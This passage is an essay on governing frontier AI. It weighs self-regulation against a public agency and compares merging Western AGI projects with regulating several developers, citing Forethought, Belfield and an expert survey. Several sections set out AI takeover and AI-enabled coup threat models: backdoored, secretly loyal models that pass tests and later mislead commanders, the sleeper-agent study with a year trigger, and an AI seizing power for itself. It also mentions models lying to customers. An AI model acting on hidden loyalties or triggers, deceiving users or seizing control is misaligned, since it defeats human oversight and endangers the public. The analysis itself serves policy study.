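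Freedom Bunker also reports Le Pogam's complaint that Amodei says nothing about how to restrain the officials who would hold the power to block models. This objection is serious because the order against Claude Fable 5 came without written reasons. A public agency would need to publish its rules, give reasons for its decisions and allow appeals, protections that brokers have through the SEC and the courts. In an emergency, the appeal could come after the order if it came quickly.

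Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency that would enforce safety testing and transparency, promote competition and protect data. They argue that the state laws and Anthropic's bill assume a public body with deep technical and legal skill, but no such body exists. They also quote Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, who thinks self-regulation can be a small part of a wider system but not a substitute for one. Unlike the accord, an agency could receive the auditors' reports and punish companies that ignored them.

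The usual defence of self-regulation is that only insiders know enough to judge frontier models and can keep up with them. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhD graduates go straight into private companies, and that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for their developers. She sees this as a reason to build independent expertise. Insiders' knowledge also has limits, since the companies themselves told NPR that evaluation is far from being able to guarantee how a model will behave.

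Money can close part of the gap in skill. Hassabis wants industry funding so that his proposed body can afford good staff and enough computing power, but industry can fund a public agency too. The main regulator of America's national banks pays its examiners from fees that banks owe by law, so a bank that dislikes a finding cannot withhold payment. A similar charge on AI developers would pay for expert staff without letting a company choose or pay its own evaluator.

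The argument that self-regulation is faster than legislation is stronger. METR's team was at work in Anthropic within five weeks of Amodei's first essay, while a law could take years. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts at least 250 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 40 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans.

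Companies could make evaluators more independent without waiting for Congress. They could pay into a common fund, and its trustees could assign evaluators to each company for fixed terms. Evaluators would then have less reason to please the company they were examining. But unless a law required it to stay, a company could leave the fund after a bad report.

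## One AI project or several: proposals to merge frontier development

Even with evaluators and standards bodies, several companies would still compete to build the most capable models. Some researchers and officials see that competition as the main danger and want one organisation to do all the most advanced training. Their proposals are mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly any mental work as well as people.

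### Who would own the project

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for an AGI programme like the Manhattan Project. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) explains how a president might create one without buying any AI company. The Defense Production Act lets the government put its own orders first and control the distribution of essential supplies. If the government took all the most advanced chips, nobody else could train a frontier model. She notes that people dispute whether this would work, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

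*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. Belfield compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the costs and get some access while the US leads. The partners would order the next generation of chips in advance, build a data centre and train one frontier model as a pilot. If that went well, they would repeat the process with each new generation. Chipmakers would then sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else for a set period. Private companies would have to join the partnership, build on its models or train smaller ones, though no law would ban them from training frontier models.

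Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. He puts the allied project first on five, including safety and resistance to misuse. It comes second on security, behind a national project, and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, and the misuse ranking depends partly on several governments being involved. Yet he expects the US to make the decisions and the allies to be able only to object or leave. The threat to leave would give them some influence, because the Netherlands makes the machines that print advanced chips and Taiwan makes most of those chips. But leaving would affect only future models, since the partnership's existing models would keep running on chips it already had.

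### Intelsat's shares and votes

An international project would need rules for sharing power among its members. The research institute Forethought suggests borrowing them from Intelsat, which governments founded in 1964 to own and run a worldwide satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* presents Intelsat as a neglected alternative to the usual models, the Manhattan Project and the physics laboratory CERN, and a relevant one because people would probably use AGI mostly for commerce.

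Intelsat's members had votes in proportion to their investment. The American member, Comsat, a private company created by Congress, started with 61% and managed the system. On major decisions, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's votes by at least 12.5 percentage points. Comsat therefore needed the support of partners holding at least 12.5 of the remaining 39 points, and the partners could pass nothing without Comsat. The founders made these rules temporary, and from 1973 a permanent agreement tied each member's share to its use of the satellites and capped its votes at 40% of the total.

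Intelsat shows that a dominant country can agree to give up some control. But the US had a strong reason to compromise, because an international telephone network, unlike an AI model, is useless without foreign partners. Forethought does not claim that an international project is the right approach, or that Intelsat is clearly a better model than the other two.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes a plan based on the precedent. A group of democracies would found the project, the US would hold 52% of the votes, and members would ban frontier training elsewhere. Every country with more than 1% of the investment would have a seat on the board. The project's stated aim would be to develop advanced AI for everyone's benefit while preventing destructive or destabilising uses. The paper attributes most of the expected gains to the project's monopoly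 on AGI and to limits that make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship.

With 52% of the votes, the US alone could carry any decision that needed a simple majority, so the other members' protection would depend on which decisions needed a larger one. It would also depend on where the machines were. The US Treasury could demand SWIFT's records because SWIFT kept a copy in Virginia. Similarly, a government with the only copy of a model on its territory could ignore a vote. The plan tries to prevent this by spreading control of the computing power and model weights among the members. Belfield would instead put the data centres in the US under American security.

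The voting rules could matter a great deal if AI started improving itself very quickly. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI might then become more powerful than every existing government. It favours a coalition of democracies, with a fixed date for renegotiating the rules, to reduce the risk of one ruler controlling the project. Votes would be weighted, with the weights fixed so that a country couldn't gain votes by rapidly creating digital citizens. The argument is tentative and concerns an extreme case, and according to the note, nobody knows how fast or concentrated such progress would be.

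### Hadshar and Davidson's case against merging

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare having one project with having several in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They define centralisation as one project doing all the pre-training, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. A government could centralise development by merging the Western projects, which are mostly American, or by closing all but the leader. Several companies training models under one strict regulator would not count as centralised.

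The first argument for merging is that rivalry gives companies a reason to hurry and neglect safety. A single project would remove most of this pressure, although teams inside it could still compete. But regulation could also slow companies down without a merger, and competition sometimes helps safety. Rivals look for faults in each other's systems, and some publish safety research to appear more responsible. Hadshar and Davidson therefore expect merging to reduce racing within the West, but perhaps not by much.

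The effect on racing with China is harder to predict. Suppose the US would reach AGI in 24 months and China in 30. The US could spend up to six months on extra safety work and still finish first. If combining its companies' computers cut the American time to 18 months, its lead would grow to 12 months. But if China merged its projects in response and also saved six months, the lead would shrink back to six, and both countries would reach AGI six months sooner. Bureaucracy could also slow a merged American project, and leaders who had justified it as a way to beat China might find it politically difficult to pause.

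Merging would also have mixed effects on the theft of model weights. One project would have fewer security systems to defend and more help from the government, but it would be a more valuable target. If it grew large enough, it could also have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies did. The government could instead help several companies meet the same high security standard. Hadshar and Davidson think that one project's weights would be harder to steal but that thieves would try harder. They expect merging to do more to stop criminals and weaker states than to stop China.

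They are more confident about access and power. Competing companies have to sell good products cheaply, but a single project could keep its best systems to itself. It would also control more resources and work more closely with the government, and fewer outside experts could expose wrongdoing. A government could require the project to let many companies adapt and sell its models. But the project could later drop that rule, whereas a company that stops serving its customers loses them to rivals.

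Hadshar and Davidson conclude that merging is "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power, but say this is very uncertain. They think how well a project is designed matters more than how many projects there are. They also say they could be wrong if, for example, regulation fails to slow competing companies or China lacks the chips to respond.

Hadshar and Davidson disagree with the claim that a single project is inevitable, which some people give as a reason to plan one now. If AGI brought in more than twice what it cost to train, for example, two projects could split the revenue and both cover their costs, even though one would be cheaper overall. That fits the AI market so far, where high training costs have not produced the monopoly that some economists expected.

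### How much depends on the risk of AI takeover

The strongest objection from readers is that concentration of power among humans matters only if humans stay in charge, so if AI systems are likely to take power themselves, preventing that should come first. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of disaster from AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend below 10%, and acknowledge that a higher estimate could change their conclusion.

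Suppose, as an invented example, that merging would cut the risk of AI takeover by a fifth but add three percentage points to the risk that a small group of people seizes power. If the takeover risk is 10%, merging removes two points and adds three; if it is 40%, merging removes eight and adds three. Assuming both disasters are equally bad, merging is better only when the takeover risk is above 15%. The objection holds only if merging makes takeover less likely. If it mostly made China hurry, a high risk of takeover would be another reason not to merge.

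Whether merging AI projects would make an AI takeover less likely depends partly on whether one careless project is enough to cause a catastrophe for everyone. Suppose each project has an independent 5% chance of losing control of a dangerous AI. The chance that at least one loses control is 5% with one project and 23% with five. Now suppose each project also has an independent 40% chance of discovering how to keep advanced AI safe. The chance that at least one succeeds is 40% with one project and 92% with five. In practice the chances would not be independent, because developers use similar methods and make similar mistakes.

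In the discussion, one author argued that a single safe and profitable system could help everyone for the next few years, because it would leave other companies with no excuse. The author accepted that this could reverse once AI became powerful enough to design world-ending weapons. Another participant later pointed out that customers had kept using capable models that lied to them, which suggests that commercial pressure for safety is weak. The author agreed that this was some evidence against the original view and had become more worried about racing, but still thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

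A different reader thought merging would greatly slow progress, and compared AI with nuclear fusion research. The reader said that fusion advanced quickly through many small projects, then stalled when most of the money went to a few large reactors of one design. Someone else replied that fusion probably needed better materials before it could progress. If a merged AI project were slower, people who fear takeover would welcome the delay, whereas Hadshar and Davidson saw slowness mainly as a threat to the American lead.

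Another objection to a single project is that a president would choose its head. If that person ignored the dangers, there would be no other Western project to take more care.

### How a small group could use AI to seize power

Even dictators need soldiers to obey orders and officials to run the government. In August 1991, when Communist hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

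*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how advanced AI could remove this protection. AI systems could replace many of the people whose cooperation a ruler needs, and developers could train these systems to obey one leader. A ruler with robot soldiers and automated ministries would not need to fear mutinies or strikes.

AI systems could also be secretly loyal to someone. For example, a developer's chief executive could hide an instruction in the model behind an army's planning software. The software might pass every test and work well for years, then mislead the army's commanders during a coup. Finally, a few people might have exclusive access to AI that is much better than everyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. Davidson and colleagues think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects, and that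 even established democracies are at risk.

Researchers have shown that parts of this are possible. In 2024 a team at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A developer can therefore hide a simple trigger in a model, but a loyalty that could guide a whole coup would be much more complicated. Exclusive access already exists in a mild form, since Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to selected organisations. It did so to prevent misuse, but sensible precautions of this kind can also put powerful tools in fewer hands.

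The most important step in the argument is still conjecture. No government can yet replace most of its soldiers and officials with AI, and nobody knows when one could or whether people would notice in time to stop it. But the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how governments may respond when a model refuses to cooperate. The Washington court accepted that a supplier could be excluded because its model might refuse during an operation, but the same refusal could protect the public if the operation were a coup.

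A single project would make exclusive access easier to keep and secret loyalties harder to detect. But when companies compete, a chief executive can use the race as an excuse to skip the checks that would reveal a secret loyalty. Hadshar and Davidson mention this only in a footnote, but it weakens the case for leaving competing companies unregulated.

A reader's reply to *AI-enabled coups* adds that people who attempted such a coup would have to trust their AI with a lot of power, and could not easily have other people supervise it. If the AI had goals of its own, it could take power for itself. People who worry about AI takeover therefore have a reason to worry about human coups too.

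### How experts rank concentration of power

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The three rounds took place between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed them all. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level was in the next five years. Examples of catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths, losses of over $100 billion and the global collapse of democracy.

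Power centralisation ranked fourth for average severity, at 3.47 out of 5. The top three risks all scored 3.49, so its exact rank means little. When the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the whole list, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

Three of the 24 risks are especially relevant to a merger. The experts estimated how likely a catastrophe would be if organisations carried on as usual, and how likely it would be if they took practical, affordable precautions.

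| Risk | Carrying on as usual | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics (racing) | 17% | 7% |
| AI misalignment (AI with unintended goals) | about 17% | 9% |

The experts expected precautions to help more with racing than with concentrated power. This fits Hadshar and Davidson's view that governments can reduce racing without merging the companies. The evidence is weak, however, because the experts were not asked whether merging would help, and each had to imagine what the precautions would be. The 95% confidence interval for power centralisation without precautions is also wide, from 12.1% to 24.8%. The definition of power centralisation includes unequal wealth, so some experts may have been thinking about rich technology companies rather than coups.

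Saeri and colleagues also warn that the experts specialised in AI risks and were not proven forecasters. People who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than the best forecasters do. The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing risks than for predicting how often catastrophes will happen.

### Safeguards for a single project

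Hastings-Woodhouse takes no side on whether to merge frontier AI development, but proposes seven safeguards in case the US government does. One would require technical staff to report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever training grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows an ability on a list of dangerous ones. Urgent warnings would go through a channel like CRITIC, which American intelligence agencies introduced in 1959 for messages to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery times from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff could also dispute a safety decision through a representative, without their managers learning who had objected.

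Both technical staff and leaders could call an emergency pause. The project would have to show that each new stage was safe before starting it, and Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to reject a new training run. Internal auditors would check how the project managed its risks, and a separate team would estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

The other three safeguards deal with foreign rivals, emergencies and automation. One office would track other countries' progress and prepare for emergencies, including the theft of model weights or an attempt by insiders to seize power. Another team would develop ways to verify compliance with an international agreement to limit AI. The board would limit how far AI systems could take over the project's research.

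These measures would help honest leaders notice mistakes, but would do less to stop leaders who wanted to abuse the project. If the president could dismiss the board, for example, its legal power to say no might have very little effect. Hadshar and Davidson also asked what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own checks, and had not seen a convincing answer.

They suggest limiting the project to pre-training and safety tests, and requiring it to share models nearly as good as its best with several companies, which would adapt and sell them. The government could also forbid it to lobby politicians or invest in the media. Sharing models is probably the most useful of these ideas, because other organisations would then have capable AI to examine what the project was doing. But only the project would have its newest model, which would be the most useful one in a coup.

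### Several developers under one set of rules

Governments could also leave several developers in place and bind them all to the same rules. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that developers could need approval from a single public body before trying to train a significantly more capable model. Belfield describes how a government could introduce this kind of requirement in stages. Developers would first notify the government of large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and eventually need permission both to train a model and to release it. They would also have to improve their security and let auditors check their data centres. A company that refused could lose the right to buy large numbers of advanced chips.

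Rules that require every company to run the same extra tests would deal with an important cause of racing, which is that a company spending three months on such tests by itself falls three months behind its competitors. The rules would have to cover models that companies use only internally, which embedded evaluators could help to check. They would not bind Chinese developers, so American companies would still have some reason to hurry.

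One developer could still move far ahead. Hadshar and Davidson suggest making the leader sell its rivals the weights of older models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. Effective computing power counts better training methods as well as more chips. Selling the weights would limit the leader's advantage but put powerful models in more places where they could be stolen. If the rivals had poor security, selling them access over the network would be safer.

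The approach also leaves a single rule-maker, which could favour one company or punish another. The Commerce Department's order against Claude Fable 5 showed that a government can take a model away from everyone with one letter. But a regulator that can only block models has less power than a project that also owns and runs them. The order did not let officials use Fable 5 in secret, whereas the people running a merged project could deny a model to the public and keep using it themselves.

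Regulating several developers therefore looks better than merging them, if a government can enforce the rules. The United States does not yet meet that condition. Trump opposes binding rules, and the September accord depends on companies keeping their promises. The case for merging would be stronger if competition became clearly dangerous and Congress still would not act, but a president who rejected rules for companies might also reject safeguards for a national project.

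A government can merge regulated companies later, but it may not be able to break up a project that has become more powerful than the institutions meant to control it. This is a good reason to try regulation first, but not to postpone designing a merged project, because a government that merged companies during an emergency would have little time to draft voting rules or give a board real authority.
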